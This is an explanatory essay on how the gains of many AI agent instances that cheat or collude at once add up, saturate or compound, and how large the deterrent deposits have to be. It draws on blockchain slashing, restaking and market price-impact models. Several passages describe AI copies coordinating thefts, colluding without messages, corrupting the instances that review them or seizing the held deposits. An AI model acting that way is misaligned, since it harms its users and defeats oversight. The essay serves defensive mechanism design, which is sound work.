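# Whether the gains from many AI instances defecting at once add up, saturate or compound

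## What does it mean for the gains of many defecting instances to add up, saturate or compound?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision. It reads and sends messages, writes code, calls other software and sometimes makes payments. A company that has trained a model can run many copies of it, each on its own task, and some copies will have access to things worth stealing, such as a customer's money, a password or the right to approve a transfer. One way to deter an agent from cheating is to hold a deposit that it, or whoever is responsible for it, loses if it cheats. To set the size of the deposit, someone has to estimate how much the agent could gain by cheating. This is fairly simple for a single agent. If a thousand copies cheat in the same hour, the total depends on how their gains combine, and multiplying one agent's gain by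 a thousand can give a figure that is far too high or far too low.

### Instances, defection and stakes

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task, context and access. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it more technically, as corresponding to an initial user and a context window (the stretch of text the model can consider at once). By this definition, one chat session is an instance, and a user who asks the chatbot to regenerate an answer creates another. Instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The paper also treats instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect a shared entity, such as a bank account. This exception matters for much of what follows, because the gains from independent thefts add up but may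 not if the instances steal from the same account.

A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, so the number of instances depends mostly on how many chips are free to run them. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, says one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reported that Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026, on its most-used internal platform alone. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a rougher estimate of about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It divides the text that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably generated in a day by the amount that would match one person's working day. The estimate measures work on tasks the model could already do, not the number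 of instances, and Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative.

Agents can be hard to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. Someone's software is later found to have used a defense contractor's network, and it is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. This matters to the three legal scholars because penalizing the wrong AI does not deter the one that misbehaved. To add up gains, it is enough to count running copies, provided that records can tell them apart. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends persistent IDs that distinguish otherwise identical instances. Such IDs are also needed to identify which instance should lose its deposit.

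*Defection* means that an instance breaks the terms on which someone trusted it, in order to gain something. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that builds a good reputation, so that customers route more and more money through it, and then keeps what it can of the money it is holding and starts again from a damaged reputation or under a new name. A *stake* is money or other value that someone posts for an instance and forfeits if the instance is caught defecting. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests stakes in the form of deposits of computing time, a public audit record on which future contracts depend, and payments that stay in escrow until someone has verified the work.

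Arbel and colleagues argue that losing a deposit would hinder an AI agent in pursuing almost any goal, because it needs resources, above all computing power. This argument applies to competent, goal-directed agents. It gives no reason to expect a confused or malfunctioning agent to respond to the risk of losing a deposit.

Gatta and colleagues calculate the payoff from cheating for one agent at a time. Suppose customers entrust an agent with a flow of money *v*. If it cheats, it can keep a fraction θ of that flow, but it loses a stake equal to a fraction κ of the flow and pays *R* to start again. Its immediate payoff is therefore (θ − κ)*v* − *R*. For example, if the flow is $10,000, the agent can keep 10%, the stake is 8% and restarting costs $100, then cheating brings in $1,000 and costs $900. That leaves $100, before counting the honest income the agent gives up. A stake of 9% would reduce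 the $100 to zero. The formula does not depend on what other agents are doing at the time. The paper mentions that one owner might run many agents at once, but leaves that case as an extension.

The omission can matter a good deal, as an example from blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers maintain together) shows. In "restaking", an operator pledges the same deposit to several services at once. Chitra and Pai (2024), in *How much should you pay for restaking security?*, consider an operator with a deposit of 1.1 units that backs two services, each of which would yield 1 unit to an attacker. If the operator attacks either service alone, it gains 1 and forfeits 1.1, so it loses money. If it attacks both at once, it gains 2 and forfeits the same 1.1. This example varies the number of services attacked by a single attacker, but the comparison carries over to many attackers, whose joint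 profit has to be weighed against all the deposits at risk.

### Total, average and marginal gain

*V(n)* is the total gain that *n* instances take together when all of them defect in the same period, before subtracting forfeited stakes. The *average gain*, *V(n)*/*n*, is the amount that each stake must cover if the group shares its takings. The *marginal gain*, *V(n)* − *V(n − 1)*, is the amount that the last instance to join adds to the total.

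Whether the gains add up, saturate or compound depends on how *V(n)* compares with the sum of what the instances could each take alone. If the instances are alike, that sum is *n* × *V(1)*.

- Gains are *additive* when *V(n)* equals the sum.
- Gains are *saturating* when *V(n)* falls below the sum because the instances draw on something limited.
- Gains are *compounding* when *V(n)* exceeds the sum because the instances can do together what none can do alone. Economists call such gains superadditive; compound interest has nothing to do with it.

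Three hypothetical thefts by 100 instances show the difference. In the first, each instance manages a separate account that holds $1,000. In the second, the instances share a till that holds $5,000, and each can take at most $1,000. In the third, each instance holds one key to a vault that contains $200,000 and needs 50 keys to open. The table gives the total gain, with the average in brackets.

| Instances defecting | Separate accounts (additive) | One till (saturating) | One vault (compounding) |
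|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 ($1,000) | $1,000 ($1,000) | $0 ($0) |
| 10 | $10,000 ($1,000) | $5,000 ($500) | $0 ($0) |
| 100 | $100,000 ($1,000) | $5,000 ($50) | $200,000 ($2,000) |

With the accounts, the marginal gain is $1,000 every time. If the accounts held different amounts, the total would be the sum of the balances, and one theft would still not affect the gain from another.

Gains from the till add up like those from the accounts for the first five instances, but the sixth finds the till empty and adds nothing. Gains can also saturate without reaching a hard ceiling. Chitra and Pai study attackers whose profit keeps growing with the number of services they attack, but ever more slowly, because buying up deposits in many services drives up the price of those deposits. In one version of their formula, the profit is the square root of the sum of the squared individual profits. An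 attack on 100 services worth $1,000 each then yields $10,000, or $100 per service, and an attack on 400 yields $20,000, or $50 per service.

The vault's marginal gain is zero for each of the first 49 instances, $200,000 for the fiftieth and zero for any after that. The average gain per instance therefore peaks at $4,000 when 50 take part and falls to $2,000 when 100 do. The case still counts as compounding at 100, since one instance alone could take nothing, but the last fifty only reduce each instance's share. Real systems have such thresholds too. Chitra and Pai note that a common type of blockchain guarantees its safety only while dishonest participants control no more than a third of the resources committed to it.

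### Simultaneous and coordinated action

The definition of *V(n)* specifies when the instances defect, but not whether they have a plan. Simultaneous instances act in the same period, and coordinated instances also follow a common plan. Copies of one model may well act simultaneously without coordinating, since the same situation can prompt the same choice in all of them. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with no other means of coordinating all flooded a shared job queue with requests.

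Timing affects the total even for the separate accounts. If the instances defect one after another over several months, the owner has time to notice the first theft and freeze the remaining balances. A shared plan adds nothing to the total in this case, because each instance can empty its account without help.

Coordination helps in the till example. Five instances are enough to empty the till, so a coordinated group of a hundred can spare the other ninety-five the risk of losing their stakes for nothing. Suppose the till also locks itself when it receives more than 20 requests in a minute. A hundred instances acting without a plan would then get nothing, whereas a coordinated hundred would send five and collect the $5,000. The total gain can therefore fall as *n* rises for an uncoordinated crowd, but it never falls for a coordinated group, which can always leave its surplus members idle.

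Opening the vault would normally require a plan, since 50 keys have to turn together. But 50 copies could conceivably turn them at once without a plan, by all reacting the same way to the same event, and a designer who relies on the difficulty of conspiring should account for this. A coordinated group could do anything an uncoordinated crowd might do, so the cautious estimate of *V(n)* assumes that the instances coordinate.

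### Gains, losses and shares

*V(n)* counts what the defectors obtain, which may be quite different from what their victims lose. Suppose that 100 instances each steal gift cards with a face value of $1,000, and that the only buyer will pay $20,000 for the lot. The victims' losses add up to $100,000, but the defectors' gains saturate at $20,000. Gains can also exceed losses. Instances that run private jobs overnight on machines that would otherwise sit idle obtain valuable computing time and cost the owner little more than the electricity.

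A stake has to be large enough relative to the gain to deter defection, but it has to match the loss to compensate the victims. In the gift-card example, a stake of $200 per instance would cancel the average gain if every defector were certain to forfeit it, but the forfeited stakes would total $20,000 and leave the victims $80,000 short. Because the concern here is what makes defection worthwhile, "gain" always refers to what the defectors gain.

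The gain of a single instance is also ambiguous. It can mean what the instance takes when it acts alone, its share of a joint haul, or what its participation adds. These amounts are the same only in the additive case. When ten instances take from the till, each could have taken $1,000 alone, an equal share is $500, and the tenth adds nothing. When exactly 50 open the vault, each could have taken nothing alone and an equal share is $4,000, but each adds the full $200,000 because the vault stays shut if any one drops out. Adding up those fifty contributions would give $10 million, fifty times what the vault contains. A tester who sees one instance fail to take anything from the vault has measured *V(1)* correctly, but can't infer *V(50)* from it.

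Shares need not be equal either. One owner may collect everything, or the instances may all be working towards the same end and have no reason to divide the gains. Arbel and colleagues point out that a cluster of copies may have identical goals, competing ones or a mixture. If the goals are identical, the group can add up its members' stakes and compare the total with *V(n)*. If they compete, each instance has to expect a share at least as large as its own stake, and a scheme that gains more in total than its members stake may still fail because they cannot agree on the split.

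### How the case can change as n grows

Gains from the same activity can add up for a few instances, compound for more and saturate for a great many. In a hypothetical payments firm, each instance can steal $1,000 from a different account, any 50 together can also open a vault holding $200,000, and the firm's bank lets no more than $300,000 leave in a day. Ten defecting instances take $10,000, the sum of what they could take separately. Fifty take $250,000, five times the $50,000 they could take separately. With 100 instances, the total reaches the bank's $300,000 limit and stops growing, but it is still three times the sum of their separate thefts. With 300 instances, the total equals that sum. A thousand instances also take $300,000, less than a third of the $1 million expected from multiplying one instance's theft by 1,000.

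In this example, the average gain per instance is $1,000 with ten instances, $5,000 with fifty, $1,000 with three hundred and $300 with a thousand. Whether the gains add up, saturate or compound can therefore be answered only for a stated range of *n*, which has to include any threshold the instances could reach. A designer who tested ten instances would find that the gains add up and might set each stake at $1,000. If defectors were certain to forfeit it, that stake would equal the average gain with ten instances and far exceed it with a thousand, but it would be $4,000 too low with fifty.

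## How large must each stake be, and when can no sum of stakes be enough?

### The average-gain rule

Suppose that *n* instances defect together, that each has a stake *s* behind it, and that each has a probability *p* of forfeiting it. Between them they gain *V(n)* and can expect to lose *p* × *n* × *s*. If they care only about the expected amount of money, joint defection pays when

*V(n)* > *p* × *n* × *s*.

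A stake deters a group of this size if it is at least *V(n)*/(*pn*), the average gain divided by the chance of forfeiting. Since the designer doesn't know how many instances will defect, the stake has to allow for the most profitable group:

*s* ≥ the largest value of *V(n)*/(*pn*) over all feasible *n*.

The feasible sizes run from one up to the number of instances that have the necessary access and could act in the same period.

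If gains are additive, the average gain is *V(1)* whatever the size of the group, so a stake of *V(1)*/*p* is enough for each instance. If gains saturate, the average never rises above *V(1)*, so the same stake is still enough and may be more than large groups require. If gains compound, the average exceeds *V(1)* for some group, and the same stake is too small for that group. In the extreme case of the vault with 50 keys, an instance acting alone gains nothing, so a stake of zero would be enough to deter it, but 50 instances acting together gain $4,000 each.

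These conclusions assume that *p* is the same for groups of every size, which may not be true. Suppose 1,000 instances each steal $1,000 from a separate account, and investigators can prove only 100 cases before the stakes are returned. A lone thief would certainly forfeit its stake, so a stake of $1,000 looks sufficient. But 1,000 thieves would lose only 100 stakes in total, so each stake would have to be $10,000 for the group to break even. The gains add up, while the expected losses saturate at 100 stakes. It is safer to write the probability as *p(n)* and estimate it separately for large groups.

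The rule also requires stakes large enough to deter joint defection, not just defection by a single instance. With a stake of $1,000, an instance that expects nobody else to turn a key has no reason to turn its own, but fifty instances that can rely on one another each risk $1,000 for $4,000. Honesty and joint defection can therefore both be stable, and a designer who checks only for lone deviations will miss the second. In *Elastic Restaking Networks*, Bar-Zur and Eyal (2025) apply the stricter test to blockchains, counting a system as secure only if every possible joint attack would leave at least one member of the attacking group worse off.

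### An example with an S-shaped gain

In many cases the total gain would rise slowly at first, then steeply, and then level off. A simple formula with this shape is

*V(n)* = *W* × *n*²/(*n*² + *k*²),

where *W* is the whole prize and *k* is the number of instances that can take half of it. Let *W* be $100 million, *k* be 1,000 and *p* be 1, so that every defector forfeits its stake.

| Instances defecting | Total gain | Average gain |
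|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990,000 | $9,901 |
| 500 | $20 million | $40,000 |
| 1,000 | $50 million | $50,000 |
| 2,000 | $80 million | $40,000 |
| 10,000 | $99 million | $9,901 |

The average gain is *W*/(*n* + *k*²/*n*). The denominator is smallest when its two terms are equal, at *n* = *k*, so the average peaks there. Its value is then *W*/(2*k*), or $50,000, so each stake has to be 500 times what one instance could take alone.

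The most dangerous group has 1,000 members. A group of 10,000 takes almost twice as much in total but would lose ten times as many stakes. Up to about 1,000 members, each newcomer adds more to the total than the current average share, which raises everyone's share. After that, each newcomer lowers that share, so a group that can choose its members would stop recruiting.

If a company deploys 10,000 instances and any of them could be among the thousand, each needs a $50,000 stake, for a total of $500 million, five times the value of the prize. At an interest rate of 5%, keeping one instance's stake locked up would cost $2,500 a year, compared with $5 for the $100 stake that a test of one instance would suggest. These figures rise in inverse proportion to the chance of forfeiting, *p*. With *p* at 10%, each stake would have to be $500,000.

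### Cost of corruption and profit from corruption

Blockchain researchers have studied the same comparison for years because many blockchains depend on it. In a *proof-of-stake* blockchain, the computers that check and approve transactions, called *validators*, deposit cryptocurrency. If there is proof that a validator broke the rules, for example by signing two conflicting versions of the ledger, the protocol confiscates some or all of its deposit. This is called *slashing*.

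*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) compares the *cost of corruption*, the least an attacker must lose to mount a successful attack, with the *profit from corruption*, the most the attacker can gain. It calls a blockchain economically safe if the cost is greater than the profit. The attacker can be a single validator, a cooperating group or an outsider who pays bribes. In the common design the paper analyzes, an attack on the ledger's consistency needs a third of the validators, so with slashing the cost of corruption is a third of all the money staked.

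The profit is harder to estimate. Deb and colleagues argue that attackers who rewrite a ledger cannot take everything recorded on it, but can profit from transactions that prompt someone to act outside the blockchain, as when an exchange pays out dollars for coins that the attackers then spend again. The relevant *V(n)* is the value of such transactions during the attack, plus side profits such as bets on the price movement that the attack causes. In June 2023 Ethereum, the largest proof-of-stake blockchain, carried about $410 billion in assets and had about $33 billion staked, so by the formula an attack would have cost around $11 billion. Deb and colleagues consider it misleading to compare that cost with the total assets.

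When an attack needs a minimum number of participants, the average gain is highest for the smallest group that can succeed. *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake* (Mamageishvili and Sudakov, 2026) derives the total deposit needed to deter attacks. If a service is worth π to attackers and an attack needs a fraction α of the deposits, a total of π/α deters every attack, however the validators divide it. For the vault, with 100 instances holding equal stakes, π is $200,000 and α is one half, so the total is $400,000, or $4,000 per instance. The average-gain rule gives the same amount.

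A smaller total can be enough if the designer chooses who posts it. Mamageishvili and Sudakov point out that a single validator can secure a service by posting the service's full value, since no attack can then succeed without that validator. In the vault example, the designer would give one instance a key that the lock always requires and put a stake of $200,000 behind that instance. The other 99 would need no stake against this theft, but the arrangement would stop working if someone copied the key.

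### One deposit behind several prizes

An AI agent may have access to a customer's bank account, email and cloud computers, with one stake behind all three. Restaking has the same structure. In the earlier example from Chitra and Pai, an operator's deposit of 1.1 backs two services, and the operator profits only by attacking both. If two operators each put 1.1 behind one service instead, attacking both services costs 2.2 and yields 2, so the profit disappears. A stake therefore has to cover everything its instance can reach in one period, and testing each kind of access separately will understate the stake required.

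*Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) analyzes the general case with many validators and services. An attack is valid if the attackers hold enough of the deposits behind each targeted service and the services' combined value exceeds the attackers' combined deposits. Profits from different services add up, but each deposit counts only once. In one example, three validators with deposits of one unit each gain 4 units by attacking four services, for a net profit of 1.

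They also show how an accident can make an attack worthwhile. Three services are worth 1 unit each, and three validators have deposited 1 unit each. Each pair of validators backs a different service, and an attack on a service needs everyone who backs it. Together the three validators would gain 3 and lose 3, so they have no reason to attack. If one validator loses its deposit through a software error, the other two control all three services and can gain 3 while losing only 2. Bar-Zur and Eyal point out that a service can also cause such a loss by confiscating a deposit unjustly, because of a bug or malice.

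One attack may destroy deposits that were deterring another, and so set off a cascade. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that a safety margin limits the damage. If the deposits of any group capable of an attack exceed the attack's profit by a fraction γ, then the sudden loss of a fraction ψ of all deposits leads to a total loss of at most (1 + 1/γ)ψ. With a margin of 10%, losing 0.1% of the deposits leads to a total loss of at most 1.1%. With a margin of 1%, the bound is 10.1%. A designer who sets stakes exactly equal to the highest average gain has no margin, so the theorem gives no bound on the loss.

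Chitra and Pai are more optimistic because their attacker is *strictly submodular*, their term for the saturating profits described earlier. With their square-root formula, the number of services worth attacking at once grows only with the square root of the total number of services, so for 10,000 services it would be on the order of 100. Chitra and Pai show that cascades then stay short if the services pay operators enough and the operators move their deposits in response to attacks. Bar-Zur and Eyal object that saturating profits are not the worst case. They also doubt that honest operators could move deposits in time, since attackers may block their transactions or the network may be congested. The optimistic result is useful if there is evidence that gains saturate, but it would be unwise to rely on it where nobody has measured the gains.

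Even when the designer knows every prize, it can be hard to tell whether a set of stakes is large enough. If the instances are identical, the designer needs to check only one figure for each group size. If they differ in their access and stakes, the designer may have to check every combination, and 30 instances form more than a billion. Bar-Zur and Eyal prove that checking security in general is co-NP-complete, so almost certainly no efficient method works for every network. They provide an efficient algorithm for symmetric networks.

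A quick, conservative test divides each service's required total, π/α, among its validators in proportion to their deposits. If no validator's shares add up to more than its deposit, the network is secure. Mamageishvili and Sudakov find that networks that pass this test save nothing by sharing deposits, because each validator could divide its deposit among its services and secure them separately. Some networks that fail the test are still secure with much less money than separate deposits would require.

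All of these results assume that the prizes are known. Durvasula and Roughgarden take the profit from each attack as given and call developing tools to estimate it an important open problem.

### When no stake is enough

The rule may require more money than the stakers have. Mamageishvili and Sudakov note that the deposits in a secure network must be worth at least as much as all the prizes together, since otherwise all the validators could attack everything at a profit. In the S-shaped example, if the owners of 10,000 instances can afford only $10,000 for each, one instance, or even 100, would lose money by defecting, but any group of between 102 and 9,898 would make a profit. Gatta and colleagues point out that raising the stakes also costs honest agents money. If a larger deposit costs more than an honest agent can earn, its owner will withdraw the agent, and the only agents left may be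 those whose owners expect other income.

A successful attack can also disable whoever would collect the stakes. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) shows in an idealized model that a large enough coalition of validators controls the process meant to punish it, although enforcement from outside the blockchain, for example by a court, can still work. Once the group reaches that size, *p(n)* falls to zero and *V(n)*/(*pn*) has no upper limit. Larger stakes would not help, because nobody could collect them. AI instances could cause the same problem if they review one another's conduct and the reviewers join the defection, or if a group seizes the computers that hold the deposits. It is therefore important to keep both the evidence and the deposits out of the instances' reach.

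The attack may instead destroy the value of the stake. Blockchain deposits usually consist of the blockchain's own currency, which is likely to fall if an attack succeeds. Many people regard this as an extra deterrent, since attackers who own the currency would lose money. Deb and colleagues argue that the fall in value deters very little without slashing. In their model, a briber promises each validator more than its normal reward if the attack fails and a small payment if it succeeds. A validator that expects failure earns more by accepting. One that expects success also gains by accepting, because its deposit will become worthless either way. The fall in value hurts honest and dishonest validators alike, and the cost of corruption is close to zero.

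This argument assumes that validators decide separately and that each expects its own choice not to settle the outcome. A single owner of a third of the currency would count the whole fall in its value as its own loss, as would a set of AI instances with a common goal, unless they had bet on the fall beforehand. But even slashing deters separate decision-makers much less when the attack itself lowers the currency's value. If an attack wipes out 90% of that value, an instance that expects the attack to go ahead anyway risks only $5,000 of a $50,000 stake by joining. A deposit of computing time has the same weakness if a successful attack shuts down the platform that would have supplied it. Dollars held at an unrelated bank would keep their value.

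### Limiting the group or the prize

If the required stake is too large, the designer can try to reduce the average gain, for example by limiting how many instances have access to the same prize. In the S-shaped example, a limit of 100 reduces the stake from $50,000 to $9,901, and a limit of ten reduces it to $1,000. A limit of 2,000 has no effect, because the most dangerous group has only 1,000 members. The limit has to cover every instance that could join, including those run by other companies and those that one owner has registered under several names, so it depends on a reliable way to identify them.

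Another way is to limit the prize. Deb and colleagues propose stricter rules for when an exchange or similar business should treat a blockchain transaction as final, which reduces the amount that attackers can extract. If only $5 million is within reach in the S-shaped example, instead of $100 million, *W* falls by 95% and so does the stake, to $2,500. If the full $100 million stays within reach but a bank lets no more than $5 million leave, small groups can still take as much as before. The cap mainly restrains large groups, which did not determine the size of the stake. The most dangerous group now has 229 members, who gain about $21,760 each, so the stake falls by only 56%.

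Defectors can gain in ways that neither limit covers. For example, a cap on transfers doesn't restrict what they earn by selling stolen data or by betting that the victim's share price will fall.

### Penalties that grow with the number of offenders

Ethereum uses a third approach, in which the loss per offender depends on how many others offend at about the same time. According to its guide to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator with a deposit of 32 ether (Ethereum's currency) immediately loses 0.0078125 ether when the protocol slashes it, about a fortieth of one percent. It must then leave the network over a period of 36 days, and on day 18 it pays a *correlation penalty*. The formula, as given in eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical handbook by Benjamin Edgington, is

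correlation penalty = min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*).

*B* is the offender's balance, *S* is the combined balance of all validators slashed within 18 days before or after the offender's slashing, and *T* is the combined balance of all active validators. The code in Ethereum's protocol specification performs the same calculation. It multiplies *S* by three, caps the result at *T*, divides by *T* and deducts that fraction of each offender's balance.

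If the slashed validators hold 1% of the total stake, each loses 3% of its balance, or 0.96 ether out of 32. At 10%, each loses 9.6 ether. At a third or more, each loses everything. An earlier edition of eth2book explains that the percentage lost is three times the percentage slashed because finalizing conflicting blocks takes at least a third of the validators. Up to a third, the total penalty grows with the square of the number of offenders, since there are more of them and each loses more.

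However, the penalty cannot exceed the deposit, which limits how much it can deter. Suppose 3,000 instances face the S-shaped gain and a similar formula determines their losses, so that each member of a group of *n* defectors forfeits *n*/1,000 of its stake, up to the whole stake. The earlier stake of $50,000 is then too small, because each member of a group of 100 would lose $5,000 and gain $9,901. To deter groups of every size, the stake has to be $100,000, twice as much as when every defector forfeits everything. Honest operators must therefore lock up more money, but an isolated mistake costs them $100 instead of $50,000.

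A penalty that grows with the number of instances caught around the same time is poorly suited to additive gains. If each of the 3,000 instances could steal $1,000 from a separate account, a lone thief would forfeit only a thousandth of its stake, so deterring it would take a stake of $1 million. Thieves who don't need one another could also spread their thefts over several months to keep the penalty low. Instances whose attack works only if they all act at once can't do this.

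A penalty for acting together can fall on honest participants who share a fault. Ethereum's guide presents this as an advantage because it encourages validators to run different software. Copies of one AI model cannot spread the risk that way, and a bug that made them all break a rule on the same day would cost their owners as much as a conspiracy. *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposes a penalty formula for a milder offense, being offline, that makes some allowance for ordinary failures. The penalty rises, up to a maximum, with how far the stake offline at a given moment exceeds its recent average. *ADR 14* (2019), a design proposal for the Cosmos blockchain system, aims its extra penalties at validators that hold a large share of the power, and a 2020 revision replaced its linear scale with an S-shaped one.

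Little evidence shows how such penalties perform against deliberate attacks. Edgington reports in eth2book that no validator had paid a correlation penalty above zero under the mechanism he describes. As far as he could tell, nearly every slashing had happened because an operator ran the same validator on two machines by mistake.

### What proposals for AI agents assume about coalitions

Most proposals for staking by AI agents derive the size of the stake from the temptation facing one agent, as Gatta and colleagues do. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a more elaborate system in which agents with different owners take on tasks, post stakes and write some of their own rules on a blockchain. Their main deterrence condition is the average-gain rule with *n* equal to one: the chance of detection, times the stake, times the fraction of the stake confiscated, must exceed the profit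 that the agent can extract.

Ruan and Zhang's list of adversaries includes coalitions of agents and a compromised company that supplies the underlying model. To find coalitions, their system flags agents who rank the options in votes unusually similarly. It also relies on using models from several suppliers. But they say the design is not guaranteed to detect coalitions below its thresholds or to protect against an untrustworthy supplier. Many copies of one model defecting together could fall under either exception. Similar rankings would also be weak evidence of their defection, because honest copies of a model presumably tend to vote alike.

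Parts of the design address the ways stakes fail. Every agent has a human owner who bears the sanctions, and a panel of people, typically seven, can freeze agents and order confiscation. Agents therefore do not control their own punishment unless they corrupt the panel. Ruan and Zhang call such bribery irrational because panel members have stakes too, and they calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67% to 80% of the task's value. That conclusion holds only if attackers can extract less than this share. It could also fail if one bribe protected thefts from several tasks, just as one deposit can be too small for several services.

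*Breaking the Secret* (2026) instead proposes turning the members of a coalition against each other. It combines deposits with rewards for agents that anonymously report their partners. In its tests, agents controlled by language models could collude by hoarding resources or blocking others' way. One configuration brought collusion close to zero in most scenarios. Without anonymity, collusion rose sharply with every language model tested, because agents expected retaliation and kept quiet. Reports also require a deposit, because agents could otherwise make false accusations for free.

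The paper claims that betrayal becomes more tempting as the group grows, which would make *p(n)* rise with *n*. If each member independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, a group of 50 would face a 39% chance of exposure, and a group of 1,000 would almost certainly be exposed. The stake needed against large groups would then be smaller than if *p* were constant. But copies of one model may not decide independently. If they reason alike, so that either all report or none do, the chance of exposure stays at 1% for a group of any size. And if one owner collects everything the copies earn, informing benefits the owner only if the reward exceeds the stakes and loot the owner loses as a result.

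## How much can many instances take from one market?

A designer who sets a stake by the average-gain rule needs an estimate of *V(n)*. Financial markets are a good place to start, because researchers have measured in detail how a trader's own orders reduce the trader's profit. Suppose that several instances learn from a confidential document that a share trading at $100 is really worth $101, and that the news will become public tomorrow. They can buy shares today and sell them tomorrow. Unlike manipulators, who profit from moving the price, these instances would earn most if it stayed at $100 while they bought. But their buying pushes the price up, and each cent of the rise reduces what they earn per share.

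### Price impact and market depth

On most stock exchanges, sellers post offers for a limited number of shares at a stated price. A small buyer takes the cheapest offer, but a large buyer uses it up and has to take more expensive ones, while other sellers notice the demand and raise their prices. *Price impact* is how far a trade moves the price against the trader. *Market depth* is how much a trader can buy or sell before the price moves by a given amount. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) report that for the most liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, the number of shares available at the best price is typically only about one ten-thousandth of a day's trading. If a million shares of the $100 company change hands each day, that is about 100 shares.

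The simplest model assumes that the price rises in proportion to the number of shares bought. Let *a* be the mispricing per share, *b* the price rise caused by each share, and *Q* the number of shares that the instances buy between them. If everyone pays the final price, then

total gain = *Q*(*a* − *bQ*).

Some markets use batch auctions, which treat all orders that arrive within a short interval as simultaneous and fill them at a single price (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). On a continuous exchange, the first buyers pay less than the last, so the total gain is larger than it would be at a single price, but still limited.

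In the example, *a* is $1. Let *b* be $1 per million shares, so that 10,000 shares move the price by a cent.

### Coordinated groups, rivals and careless copies

A coordinated group chooses the *Q* that maximizes its total gain. It buys until the price has moved halfway to the true value, at *Q* = *a*/(2*b*), for a total gain of *a*²/(4*b*). Here the group buys 500,000 shares at $100.50 and earns $250,000. The number of instances doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand instances together earn no more than one with enough money to buy all the shares itself.

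If each instance keeps its own profit, it has less reason to limit its order, because an extra share raises the price for everyone and the buyer bears only part of that cost. When the others order *R* shares between them, an instance's most profitable order is (*a* − *bR*)/(2*b*). If all *n* instances choose their orders this way, each orders *a*/((*n* + 1)*b*), and their total gain is *na*²/((*n* + 1)²*b*). A hundred instances then push the price to within a cent of the true value and make about $9,800 between them.

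Copies might also ignore one another's orders. Each then orders *a*/(2*b*), as it would alone, and the total gain is *n*(2 − *n*)*a*²/(4*b*). Two copies together buy a million shares, which raises the price to $101 and leaves no profit. Three copies raise it to $101.50 and lose fifty cents on each of their 1.5 million shares.

| Instances | Coordinated group | Rivals who allow for one another | Copies that each trade as if alone |
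|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $250,000 | $222,222 | $0 |
| 3 | $250,000 | $187,500 | −$750,000 |
| 10 | $250,000 | $82,645 | −$20 million |

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) derives the same orders for AI traders and adds a case where each trader expects the others to trade as if alone and adjusts its own order accordingly. With two traders, each orders half of what it would alone, and their total happens to equal what a coordinated pair would buy. With three or more, each expects the others to leave no profit, so nobody trades.

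The total gain therefore depends on what the copies believe about one another, but in this market it never exceeds $250,000. A coordinated group earns (*n* + 1)²/(4*n*) times as much as the same number of rivals, which is 12.5% more for two instances and about 25 times as much for a hundred. A common owner could coordinate the instances by telling each one how much to buy. Copies might also coordinate without exchanging messages if each knew how many there were and recognized that the others would reach the same decision. Each would then order *a*/(2*bn*).

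### A limit on each instance's position

Buying 500,000 shares would cost about $50 million, and few instances will control that much money. Suppose each instance can hold at most 10,000 shares, worth about $1 million, and buys that many.

| Instances | Shares bought | Final price | Total gain | Gain per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $100.01 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| 10 | 100,000 | $100.10 | $90,000 | $9,000 |
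| 50 | 500,000 | $100.50 | $250,000 | $5,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | $101.00 | $0 | $0 |

The gains nearly add up for the first ten instances, then begin to saturate. The fiftieth instance adds only $100 to the total, and every instance after that reduces it.

Predicting each other's orders does little to help rivals avoid this outcome. With up to 99 rivals, each one's best order is still the full 10,000 shares, even if it predicts exactly what the others will do. Ninety-nine rivals earn $9,900 in total, the same as one instance alone. A coordinated group of 100 could still earn $250,000 if each member bought 5,000 shares.

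The cautious estimate of *V(n)* assumes that the instances coordinate, so the average gain per instance is $9,900 for one instance, $5,000 for fifty and $2,500 for a hundred. The average is highest for a lone defector, so the designer can base the stake on what one instance could gain alone, as with other saturating gains. The position limit keeps this stake low. Without the limit, one instance could take $250,000 by itself, and its stake would have to match that amount.

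If the instances buy one after another and the price climbs steadily, the early shares cost less, and on average the instances pay half of the final impact. This changes the figures but not the pattern. Together they can then earn at most *a*²/(2*b*), or $500,000, which takes a hundred instances each buying the limit of 10,000 shares. Any further buyers pay more than the shares are worth.

### The square-root law

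Measurements suggest that the price doesn't rise in proportion to the size of a large order. It rises roughly with the square root:

price impact = *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*).

Here the impact is a percentage of the price, *σ* is the share's typical daily movement (its volatility), *V* (without the *n*) is the number of shares traded in a day, and *Y* is a constant close to one. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

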